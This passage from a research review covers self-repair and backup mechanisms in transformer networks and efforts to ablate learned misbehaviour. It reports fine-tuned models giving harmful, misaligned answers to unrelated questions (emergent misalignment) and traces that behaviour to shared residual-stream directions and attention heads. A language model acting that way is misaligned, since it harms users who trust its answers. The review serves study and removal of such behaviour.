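The test is also somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads responded, so a method that does much the same thing should recover them. To address this, Gong and colleagues drew up a second list using only the intact network. It contained five heads that attend to the correct name and are built to copy it but contribute little to the output. Three of them were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation found the five heads with an ROC-AUC of 0.983, while single ablation scored 0.444, worse than chance.

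In the most convincing control, Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other heads as the primary set. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage their removal caused, the size of the change in the output, and their depth in the network. With these sets, the method found the backups with an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

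The results also depend on choosing the right primary set. A partial set is good enough, since one of the three name movers alone gives a score of 0.94. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowers the score to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74. Gong and colleagues treat finding the primary set as a separate problem and do not address it, so somebody looking for backups of a selection criterion would first have to find the criterion.

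A high rank does not prove that a head repairs anything, so Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held other heads at their outputs from the intact network to stop them from responding. Holding the eight documented backups this way removed a further 0.57 of the margin. Holding the eight heads the method ranked highest removed 0.90, although only four of them were documented backups. Holding eight random heads removed 0.27, with wide variation. The method had apparently found heads that take part in the repair but are missing from the original list.

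Gong and colleagues also added the top eight heads to a circuit without backups, to see whether it would match the full network more closely. They measured how much the margin falls in each when the name movers are removed. The two falls differed by 0.47 without the added heads and by 0.24 with them. For the documented circuit, the difference was 0.30. The smallest difference, 0.18, came from using the top eight heads ranked by their effect after removal, without the subtraction. Only one of those eight is a documented backup, so a close match evidently doesn't show that the heads are the right ones.

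### The best list of backups is not the best list to ablate

Gong and colleagues also ablated the name movers together with eight heads from each ranking. They wanted to reproduce the effect of removing the documented backups, so they counted extra damage as a fault. It may not be a fault when the goal is to stop a behaviour.

| Ablated with the name movers | Correct name preferred |
|---|---|
| 8 documented backups | 71% |
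| Top 8 by conditional co-ablation | 78% |
| Next 8 by conditional co-ablation | 55% |
| Top 8 by the best gradient-based score | 18% |

The gradient-based selection included none of the documented backups, yet it was the only one that reversed the network's choice. At 18%, the network usually preferred the repeated name, so it was still choosing between the names rather than guessing. The ablation also did more general damage, changing the network's predictions on unrelated text about three times as much as removing the top eight heads by conditional co-ablation did. Still, heads that matter in the intact network are sometimes a better target than the backups of later heads, as the result for the S-inhibition heads also suggests.

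The evidence from other mechanisms and models is weaker. GPT-2 small's name-choosing circuit is the only one with a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues used indirect tests elsewhere. In twelve further tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, they compared each head's growth score with how much it contributed to the repair on new prompts. The correlation was positive in eleven of the twelve, but its average was only 0.12.

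They then tried eight models from six other families, with up to 8 billion parameters, on the task of continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens. They took each model's four strongest induction heads as the primary set and ablated them together with the ten highest-ranked heads. In all eight models, this did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as ablating ten random heads. In five of the eight, it also did more damage than ablating the model's next ten induction heads.

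However, the best gradient-based score, calculated on the intact networks, did about as well, with an average factor of 6.9 across the families against 6.7 for conditional co-ablation. Either these circuits have few backups that are silent in the intact network, or the test cannot detect them. The second is quite possible, because removing any important head increases total damage, whether or not that head is a backup. The evidence that comparing two conditions has a large advantage therefore comes from only one circuit in one small model.

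### Looking for a second circuit

A researcher can also remove everything found so far and repeat the whole search. If the network has a second mechanism for the same job, it should now be the strongest one left. Unlike conditional co-ablation, this method does not assume that the backup consists of single heads that grow in importance.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this for a distinction of meaning: whether a sentence should end with a person, as in "The bridge was inspected by the engineer", or a thing, as in "The bridge was flooded by the storm". They used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection in GPT-2 small and in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, then kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. This set contained 1.74%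 of the connections in the Qwen model and between 7% and 13% in the others.

Ablating just the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced the restored share to below 10% in all four models. Ablating other sets of 20 had no comparable effect. Punzo and colleagues then removed the top 20 connections, and later the full circuit. They searched again after each removal and found no strong backup.

This is the clearest counterexample here to the idea that language models always have backup mechanisms. It includes GPT-2 small, which therefore seems to have backups for one task but none of similar strength for another.

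One reason for caution is that the most important connections include the one from the input to the first MLP. Wang and colleagues found that this was the only MLP layer in GPT-2 small whose removal by itself had a large effect on choosing the name, so many tasks may depend on it. If the main mechanism and a backup both depend on this connection, cutting it would disable both, and the second search would not find the backup. Random sets of connections would rarely include this one, so they are not a sufficient control. It would help to check whether the models could still do unrelated tasks without the 20 connections.

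The circuits also cover only part of what the models can do. Punzo and colleagues searched on sentence pairs that each model already got right, 45% to 50% of the total, and they caution that the circuits may be neither complete nor unique. When they changed both the sentences and the expected answers, using names such as those of people, GPT-2 small's circuit got 5% right while the full network got 86%. Some other part of the network evidently handles the distinction there. This complicates removing a criterion nearly as much as a backup does, because an ablation that works on the tested sentences may do nothing on others.

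### Many circuits, fewer mechanisms

Different searches on the same network often return different circuits, but the number of valid circuits can far exceed the number of copies of the mechanism. Suppose a network has n identical copies, any one of which is enough to produce the behaviour. Every non-empty selection of copies reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so there are 2ⁿ − 1 valid circuits. Three copies give 7 circuits and ten give 1,023, although ending the behaviour takes only three and ten ablations respectively.

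Méloux and colleagues (2025) counted the valid explanations of very small networks trained on logical functions by checking every possibility. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found a network could have several circuits that make no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that fit the network's internal workings equally well. These numbers grew rapidly with network size. Since the usual tests accept all of these explanations, passing the tests does not show that an explanation is the only one.

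Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same thing in five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had five random words followed by a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and the model had to supply the sixth. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture. They ran a greedy search three times for each model and condition, which produced 75 circuits.

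The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but the connections found for one frequency band also helped with words from the others, suggesting that the models did not have a separate mechanism for each band. In the four larger models, a core of connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits that did the same job. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In those networks, the procedure found two distinct mechanisms.

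They attribute this to the greedy search, which has to keep one of several interchangeable connections, as in the invented either-suffices network. Which one it keeps depends on small differences in the input. Much of the variety in the 75 circuits therefore comes from the search. The circuits share a stable core, and the redundancy is in individual connections around it, not in 75 complete copies.

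A stable core is a more promising target for ablation than any single circuit. One can find it by running the search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend. But this procedure tends to leave out true duplicates. If two copies are interchangeable and each search keeps one at random, each copy appears in only about half of the circuits, so a majority rule may discard both. For ablation, it is safer to also take the union of the circuits and test whether removing it has a larger effect than removing the core.

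Ablating a whole circuit did stop the copying. For each of the five models, Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a search threshold at which ablating the resulting circuit reduced accuracy to 0%. That circuit contained 2.6% of the connections (roughly 2,100) in the largest model and 33% in the smallest. It is hard to tell whether ablations that large, particularly in the smallest model, removed the copying mechanism specifically or much of the network's ability to do anything.

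## Self-repair in larger language models, and two explanations of it

In GPT-2 small, researchers can identify the heads that take over from ablated name movers. In larger models, researchers have also measured how much of a lost effect the later layers restore, and have tried to explain why.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball", and tracked the logit of the model's top-ranked word. For every attention layer and every MLP, they measured the direct effect on this logit and the total effect of replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

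For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect the opposite, since ablation removes a layer's own contribution and can also disrupt later layers that use it. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, so a layer's direct effect was a bad predictor of what ablating it would do.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 raise the top word's logit much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. In the intact model, many of the late MLPs lower the top word's logit, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation, these MLPs lowered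 it less.

Both responses hide the effect of an ablation, but only one preserves a useful output. In the earlier toy case y = x + f, the later component f output 0 until x was removed, then supplied the missing value. In the erasure case, f always equals −x and cancels it, so removing x again has zero total effect, but only because the output was already 0.

The two responses were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention contributed more in earlier layers, and by layer 23 nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs. When layer 23 was ablated, its direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation, so the compensation was close to proportional to the loss.

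These figures concern only the logit. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether attention layer 20 also replaced information that layer 18 had been supplying to other layers. A selection criterion probably acts mostly by passing scores to other components, so the 70% figure may not apply to it.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one attention head at a time in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, using ordinary text (a million tokens for most models). They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3.

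By this measure, the models partly repaired the loss of many heads in their later layers, but fully repaired the loss of hardly any. The amount of repair varied widely around these averages. For the same head, the network might repair almost nothing on one word and more than the head had contributed on the next, so that the model did better without it. One head in Pythia-410M had sizeable direct effects, but these had no clear relation to what happened when Rushing and Nanda ablated it. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation or to follow simple rules.

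They did identify two mechanisms. The first is almost trivial. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. A head's output often points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter, and LayerNorm then divides everything that is left by a smaller number. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

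change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% rescaling makes up for more than a third of the 0.5 loss without any compensation from later components.

The result depends on the value that replaces the head's output. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another head in that model's last layer sometimes raised the correct word's logit, even on tokens where the head itself had been raising that logit.

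Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling contributes around 30%, but they give this figure both as a share of the self-repair and as a share of the head's direct effect, which are different quantities. The exact share hardly matters for removing a criterion, because rescaling multiplies the whole margin between two options by a positive number. This can hide the size of an ablation's effect, but it cannot restore a preference that the ablation has removed.

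The second mechanism is a finer-grained version of the erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw. A few neurons in the last MLP layer lower the logit of the correct word in the intact model, and lower it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensate vary between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so a researcher could not draw up a short, fixed list of neurons to ablate along with the head.

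Rushing and Nanda began by assuming that models repair themselves in some purposeful way. After finding that LayerNorm played a part, they thought much of the self-repair might be a side effect of forcing activations into combinations that no input produces. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) provides some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. The study compared ablating a block of an image-processing model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block had computed. Compensation depended on the block's content and not on the size of the disturbance, which makes a general reaction to damage unlikely, at least in that model.

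### Recruitment or release

Two explanations remain for the part of self-repair that later components carry out. The first is that the network has dormant components that become active after ablation. Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, is based on this explanation. The second is that components downstream of a signal constantly oppose it. Ablating the signal's source leaves them less to oppose, so their opposition weakens, which looks like repair.

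The second kind of component certainly exists. Rushing and Nanda describe copy suppression, found by McDougall and colleagues (2023), in which an attention head in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of a word that the model is already about to predict. When a researcher ablates the heads that promote the word, the suppressing head has less to suppress, so it lowers the logit less. This explains part of the backup behaviour in the name-choosing task, where the negative name movers respond in this way.

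A single ablation cannot settle which explanation is right for a given component, because both predict that the component's contribution will rise afterwards. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) instead removed ten heads from Pythia-410M, one after another, that retrieve information from earlier in the text. As more heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more and copy suppression weakened, until it had almost disappeared by the tenth.

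The same study then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct connections to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads again opposed the answer less, or at least contributed more to it. The backup heads contributed, on average, the same as before or slightly less. They must therefore react to something other than losing direct input from the retrieval heads, perhaps to a change that reaches them through intermediate components. On this evidence, one model has two kinds of response, and neither explanation covers both.

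### A scale for ablations

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that release explains self-repair much more generally. They treat an ablation as one point on a continuous scale and measure what later components do at several points on it.

Ahmad and colleagues had each model read statements and answer "True" or "False". Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They then looked for the core, the neurons that carry most of the difference between the two verdicts.

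Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. A dose λ means setting the neuron to

m − (λ/2)Δ.

At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value and the model is intact. At λ = 0 it has the midpoint value, which is the same for both statements and so no longer distinguishes true from false. At λ = −1 it has the value it would normally have for the other statement in the pair, which reverses the signal.

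To see why the scale is useful, suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Removing the signal means setting the activation to 4. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which for the true statement is a dose of −2, twice as far from the midpoint as full reversal. For the false statement it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal that the statement is false. Zero ablation therefore sends the later layers a "false" signal for every statement, even if the researcher thinks of it as deleting the neuron. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average if the data contain equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose can be far from 0 on any one pair.

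This may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, so on this view the size of the intervention was unknown and varied from prompt to prompt.

### Reading a counterweight

To measure what a later component contributes at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues give it the activation it would have had on the partner statement and record how far the margin for the correct answer falls. A positive contribution E means that the component supports the correct answer, and a negative one means that it opposes it. For doses between +1 and −1 they find that

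E = own + γλ,

where own and γ (gamma) are fixed numbers for each component. The slope γ is the component's response to the core's signal. If it is negative, they call the component a counterweight, and if it is positive, a relay. The other term, own, is what the component contributes at a dose of 0. At that point the core is the same for both statements, so whatever the component still knows about which one is true must have reached it by another route.

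One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B has own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. The line gives these contributions:

| Dose | Core's signal | Contribution from the line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Intact | −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79 |
| 0 | Removed | −0.39 |
| −1 | Reversed | −0.39 + 0.40 = +0.01 |

In the intact model, the neuron's measured contributions were close on true and false statements, at −0.77 and −0.75. After reversal they were also close, at +0.02 and +0.05.

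Removing the signal therefore improves the neuron's contribution by 0.40, which a standard ablation study would count as self-repair. But the neuron still pushes against the correct answer, half as strongly as in the intact model. It clearly supports the correct answer only at doses beyond −1, where the core activations are more extreme than any statement in the data produces.

### How strong the evidence is

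Ahmad and colleagues tested models from four families and found that one or two neurons made up the core in each. The margins below are the sums for a true statement and its false partner.

| Model | Core neurons | Margin, intact | Margin, core reversed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
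| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

These few neurons have a remarkably large effect, but the last column overstates what ablating them would do, because it comes from reversing the signal. If the margin changes linearly with the dose, removing the signal would reduce the margin by only half as much, or 26% to 28%. Even after full reversal, the average margin favoured the correct answer in all four models, so much of the judgment evidently comes from elsewhere in the network.

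They then examined 81 later components, mostly single neurons, chosen in advance because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of them: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. To test whether the response was linear, they fitted a straight line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Components whose input weights line up closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, as expected if the response is part of the fixed wiring.

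They also checked whether rescaling could explain the change, and found that it could account for at most 4.5% of it in the components they audited. Rescaling multiplies a component's contribution by a positive factor, so it cannot turn opposition into support. This result does not contradict Rushing and Nanda, because swapping in a partner's value does not necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a head's output does.

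A straight line is evidence against a component that stays silent until the signal drops below some threshold and then switches on, but it is not conclusive. The two held-out doses lie between doses already used in the fit, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might have passed the same test. The points are also averages over hundreds of pairs, which could still form a line if a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each pair.

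The scope is also narrow, with one true/false task and the answer read at a single position. The work is a preprint from October 2026, and its code is not yet public. Because of how the 81 components were chosen, the proportion of counterweights to relays is weak evidence about networks in general. The only other circuit tested was the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all of them as counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup heads found there were just releasing a coupling that was active from the start.

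That conclusion depends on how broadly one uses the word. Gong and colleagues measured the eight backup heads' combined contribution to the correct name's margin as 0.57 in the intact network and 1.68 with the name movers ablated. If we treat that ablation as a dose of 0, which is only approximately true, the heads lie on a line with own = 1.68 and γ = −1.11. Because the slope is negative, they would count as a counterweight. Yet they support the correct name before the ablation and about three times as strongly afterwards, which is what most people would mean by a backup. A negative slope shows that the response is built in and graded, but not that the component was working against the answer.

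### What each explanation predicts for removing a criterion

Two invented networks illustrate the practical difference. As before, a network picks A over B when its margin is above zero, and a slight bias toward B subtracts 0.5 from the margin. Each network has a main criterion and one later component with a slope of −1.

In the first network, the criterion adds 3 to the margin. The later component has own = 0, so it subtracts 1 in the intact network and contributes nothing once the criterion's signal is gone. In the second network, the criterion adds 2. The later component has own = +1, so it contributes 0 in the intact network and 1 once the signal is gone.

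| | Pure release (own = 0) | Dormant backup (own = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, intact | 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Margin, criterion's signal removed | 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Direct effect of the criterion | 3 | 2 |
| Total effect of the criterion | 2 | 1 |
| Self-repair | 1 | 1 |
| Choice after the ablation | B | A |

The slope and the amount of self-repair are the same in the networks, but the ablation ends the preference for A in only one of them. Self-repair of the first kind reduces the measured effect of the ablation without protecting the goal. The own term, which is the contribution that remains when the signal is gone, determines the outcome. To remove a criterion, it therefore makes sense to set its signal to a dose of 0, measure the later components at that dose, and ablate those that still favour the goal.

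Conditional co-ablation would rank these two components correctly, because it ranks components by how much the size of their effect grows once the criterion is ablated. That size falls from 1 to 0 in the first network and rises from 0 to 1 in the second. The method would not select the counterweight, which does no harm here because ablating the counterweight after the criterion changes nothing. Ablating the counterweight alone would be a mistake, since it would raise the margin in favor of A from 1.5 to 2.5.

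The two cases are easier to confuse when a researcher reverses the signal instead of removing it. At a dose of −1, the first network's criterion contributes −3 and its counterweight contributes +1. The counterweight now supports A instead of opposing it, so it looks like a backup that preserves the goal, but at a dose of 0 it would have contributed nothing. Steering a model strongly against a preference could produce this pattern in many components at once.

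In the true/false task, 19 of the 52 counterweights have a positive own term, according to the fitted values that Ahmad and colleagues list, but the term exceeds 0.02 in only three, all in Mistral-7B. Two of those three already support the correct answer in the intact model. The third, a neuron in layer 24, has own = +0.095 and γ = −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model. The fitted line predicts that it supports the correct answer once the core's signal is removed. It would look like a dormant backup to anyone who compared only those two conditions, and for practical purposes it is one, though its contribution is less than 2% of the model's average margin for a single statement.

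For this task, then, recruited backups among the 81 components would barely hinder removing the signal. The larger obstacle is the rest of the margin, which comes from parts of the network that contribute to the verdict whether or not anyone ablates the core. A dose of 0 also requires pairs of inputs on which the mechanism gives opposite answers. These are easy to write for true and false statements. For a goal, a researcher would have to know the criterion fairly well to construct matched situations in which it ranks the same options differently.

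### Why training might produce redundancy

Spare mechanisms take up room in a network even though it never loses a component in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused them in GPT-2 small. Dropout may well contribute there, but it cannot be necessary, because the Chinchilla model that showed the Hydra effect was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that gradient descent occasionally breaks a component while adjusting the weights, so a network that can work without that component does better during training, even if the ability is useless later.

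Rushing and Nanda prefer an explanation they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the input to many layers is a draft of the final answer, which each layer adjusts to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it also adds a signal to the residual stream that the job is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing and the next capable head does the job instead. This requires no component that detects damage, and the redundancy is a by-product of how the model normally works.

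Some of their experiments fit this hypothesis well. They multiplied a head's output by three and added it to the head's input. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, as expected if part of its output signals that the task is done. Other heads contributed more, which the hypothesis does not predict. The backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text without any ablation, and they start copying names in the name-choosing task when given the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

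However, self-repair may not extend to every mechanism. Rushing and Nanda's impression is that the network does not repair previous token heads and induction heads, perhaps because they are used on nearly every input and the network has dedicated heads for the work. They also point out that some circuits have specialised stages that later layers do not repeat, such as the S-inhibition heads. If that holds more widely, ablation could be more effective at removing a selection criterion, because the S-inhibition heads are the part of the name-choosing circuit that most resembles one.

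A more theoretical possibility is that learning itself favours error correction. *Simple versus Short*, a 2024 essay by Daniel Murfet, considers Bayesian learning, which weights every possible setting of a model's parameters by how well it explains the data. A solution gets more weight if many settings close to it work nearly as well. Suppose a program has a small probability h of misreading one symbol of its own code each time it runs, and a misreading spoils the answer. If it runs three times and takes a majority vote, it fails only when at least two runs go wrong, which has a probability of about 3h². For h = 1%, the vote reduces the chance of failure from 1% to about 0.03%. The redundant program tolerates small disturbances far better, so more of the settings near it work nearly as well.

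Murfet shows that, in a formal model of this kind, symbols protected by error correction add less to the complexity that Bayesian learning penalises. Bayesian learning therefore favours a program that corrects its errors over an equally long and equally accurate one that doesn't. It is unknown whether gradient descent on neural networks does the same, but the essay names backup heads as a good candidate for an example.

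## Removing learned misbehaviour from a language model

Some researchers have ablated parts of language models to stop them from producing offensive text or harmful advice. These behaviours are closer to the unwanted goals that make a selection criterion worth removing. The ablations of factual recall and name choice targeted useful abilities, only to find out how they work.

### Cutting 12 of 11,611 connections

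GPT-2 small learned from web text, some of it abusive, and often continues an abusive passage in the same tone. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, tried to stop this by cutting connections between components. They treated the network as 158 nodes: the input, the output, 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. Each node reads the sum of earlier nodes' outputs, so nearly every pair is connected, giving 11,611 connections. Cutting the connection from head A to head B removes A's output from what B reads, but all other nodes still receive it. This is more precise than ablating A, which may have several functions.

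A search chose the connections. Each one had a number w between 0 and 1, and the receiving node got

w × (the sender's output) + (1 − w) × (a replacement value),

where the replacement was either zero or the sender's average output. Every w started at 1, which is the intact network. Gradient descent then adjusted these numbers, and not the network's weights, to minimize

(loss on ordinary text) − α × (loss on toxic text) + λ × (a penalty on cuts).

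Loss measures how badly the network predicts a text, so the search looked for cuts that hurt its prediction of toxic posts without hurting its prediction of ordinary web pages. The penalty grew over time, so the search first found effective cuts and then dropped the unnecessary ones. At the end, the researchers rounded every w to 0 or 1. This left 12 cuts when the replacement values were zeros and 84 when they were averages.

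| Version | Toxicity of continuations (0 to 1) | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.453 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned instead | 0.009 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

The 12 cuts lowered the toxicity of the network's output by 28% and barely affected its performance on other text. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same two losses nearly eliminated toxicity, but the network then predicted ordinary text very badly when it followed a toxic passage. On the prompts that had produced the most toxic responses from the intact network, the 12 cuts reduced the toxicity score from 0.944 to 0.567. Some of that drop would probably have occurred without the cuts, because a prompt chosen for one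 extreme response tends to produce a milder one the next time.

The cuts did not remove the network's ability to produce toxic text. It predicted such text about as well as before, and slightly better with 84 cuts, although the search was meant to make it worse. Li, Davies and Nadeau were looking for connections whose removal would block the paths the behaviour needs, rather than for a circuit that can produce it. If those paths are redundant, the search has to block all of them, but a penalty on the number of cuts discourages that. Cutting 12 connections may have blocked only some of the paths. Toxicity may also have no single mechanism, since it depends on many separate word choices.

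In a much smaller network that recognises handwritten digits, the method did completely remove the ability to recognise the digit 3. Removing 400 of about 38,000 connections lowered accuracy on that digit from nearly perfect to 21%, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

### Misbehaviour that spreads from narrow training

In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues reported misbehaviour that looks more like a general disposition. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the training prompts presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the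 code alone cannot explain it.

Later studies mostly fine-tune open-weight models on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. General damage to the model also lowers the misalignment rate, because incoherent answers do not count as misaligned. A lower rate is therefore weak evidence that an ablation removed the misbehaviour unless coherence stays high.

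Many of these studies fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra weights called an adapter. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions the change to each weight matrix can have.

The effect may be less stable than early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. Differences in response length largely explained why, in the paper's first experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once.

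### A direction shared by several models

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a single direction in the residual stream that carries the misbehaviour. They used a difference of means. In its usual form, the researcher collects misaligned and aligned answers, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts:

v = (mean activation on misaligned answers) − (mean activation on aligned answers).

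*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports their results. When the same model was fine-tuned on different datasets, the resulting directions had cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers. A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. Ablating the direction at every layer reduced one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Ablating it only at layer 24, where it had been computed, left 4%, as one would expect if later layers partly restore the signal. Ablating the same direction removed 90% and 78% of the misaligned answers in two models fine-tuned on other data.

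Another experiment removed the direction only from the adapter's output. Misaligned answers fell only from 17% to 13%, so most of the misbehaviour remained, even though fine-tuning had changed nothing but the adapter. Nadaf reports a cosine of 0.04 between the misalignment direction and a rank-one adapter's output. The direction therefore makes up about 0.04², or 0.16%, of the output's squared length, and removing it barely changes the output. Later components, whose weights fine-tuning did not change, apparently turn the rest of the adapter's output into the misalignment signal.

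### Many components, one direction

Because the residual stream is a sum, a later layer that reads the amount along the direction v receives only the total from all components. Ablating one component removes only its share, while ablating v at every layer removes the total, including whatever backup components add. Ablating v can still fail to remove the behaviour if other directions carry the same information.

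In this invented network, as in the earlier ones, a bias of −0.5 works against option A and a criterion adds 2 in its favour. Attention heads write the criterion's signal along v, or along both v and a perpendicular direction w, and a later layer adds up what it reads.

| How the heads write the 2 points | Margin, intact | One head ablated | Direction v ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four heads, all along v | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
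| One head, half along v and half along w | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four heads, each half along v and half along w | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the top row only directional ablation changes the choice, and in the middle row only ablating the head does. In the bottom row neither is enough, and the researcher has to ablate either both v and w or all four heads.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, provide some evidence that real models resemble the top row. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and computed a misalignment direction for each. They copied one attention head's output at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this turned the original's layer 23 activations towards that model's misalignment direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five of 368 for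 all three models.

To test whether the heads matter, they replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the outputs of the same heads in the original model on the same text. This undoes the effect of fine-tuning on those heads but preserves their original function, so it is less disruptive than zero or mean ablation. The last column below gives the average shift caused by replacing all five heads' outputs, divided by the average shift between the complete original and fine-tuned models.

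| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced | Share of the shift from the five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 22% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 48% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 52% |

The five heads clearly matter, and replacing them did not reduce coherence. But they account for at most about half of the movement towards the direction. The rest presumably comes from other heads and from MLPs, which is consistent with many components writing to one direction. Misbehaviour also fell least in the medical model, where the five heads contributed the smallest share of the movement.

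This supports the mechanism without quite proving it. The rates come from nine questions with 16 answers each. Haseeb and Tahir also chose heads by how much each contributes to the direction, so their method would not find a head that promotes misbehaviour in some other way. Soligo and colleagues obtained sharp falls by ablating a direction, but they used a different model and different questions. A fair comparison would ablate the five heads alone, the direction alone, and then both together in the same model.

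### When one direction is not enough

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that emergent misalignment has one general direction. They computed directions from models trained on a wider range of data, including code. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a mean cosine of 0.77, close to the earlier result, but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Format seems to be part of the reason for the low cosine with code. When they rewrote the medical advice as code with the same content, the resulting direction in a Qwen model had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original.

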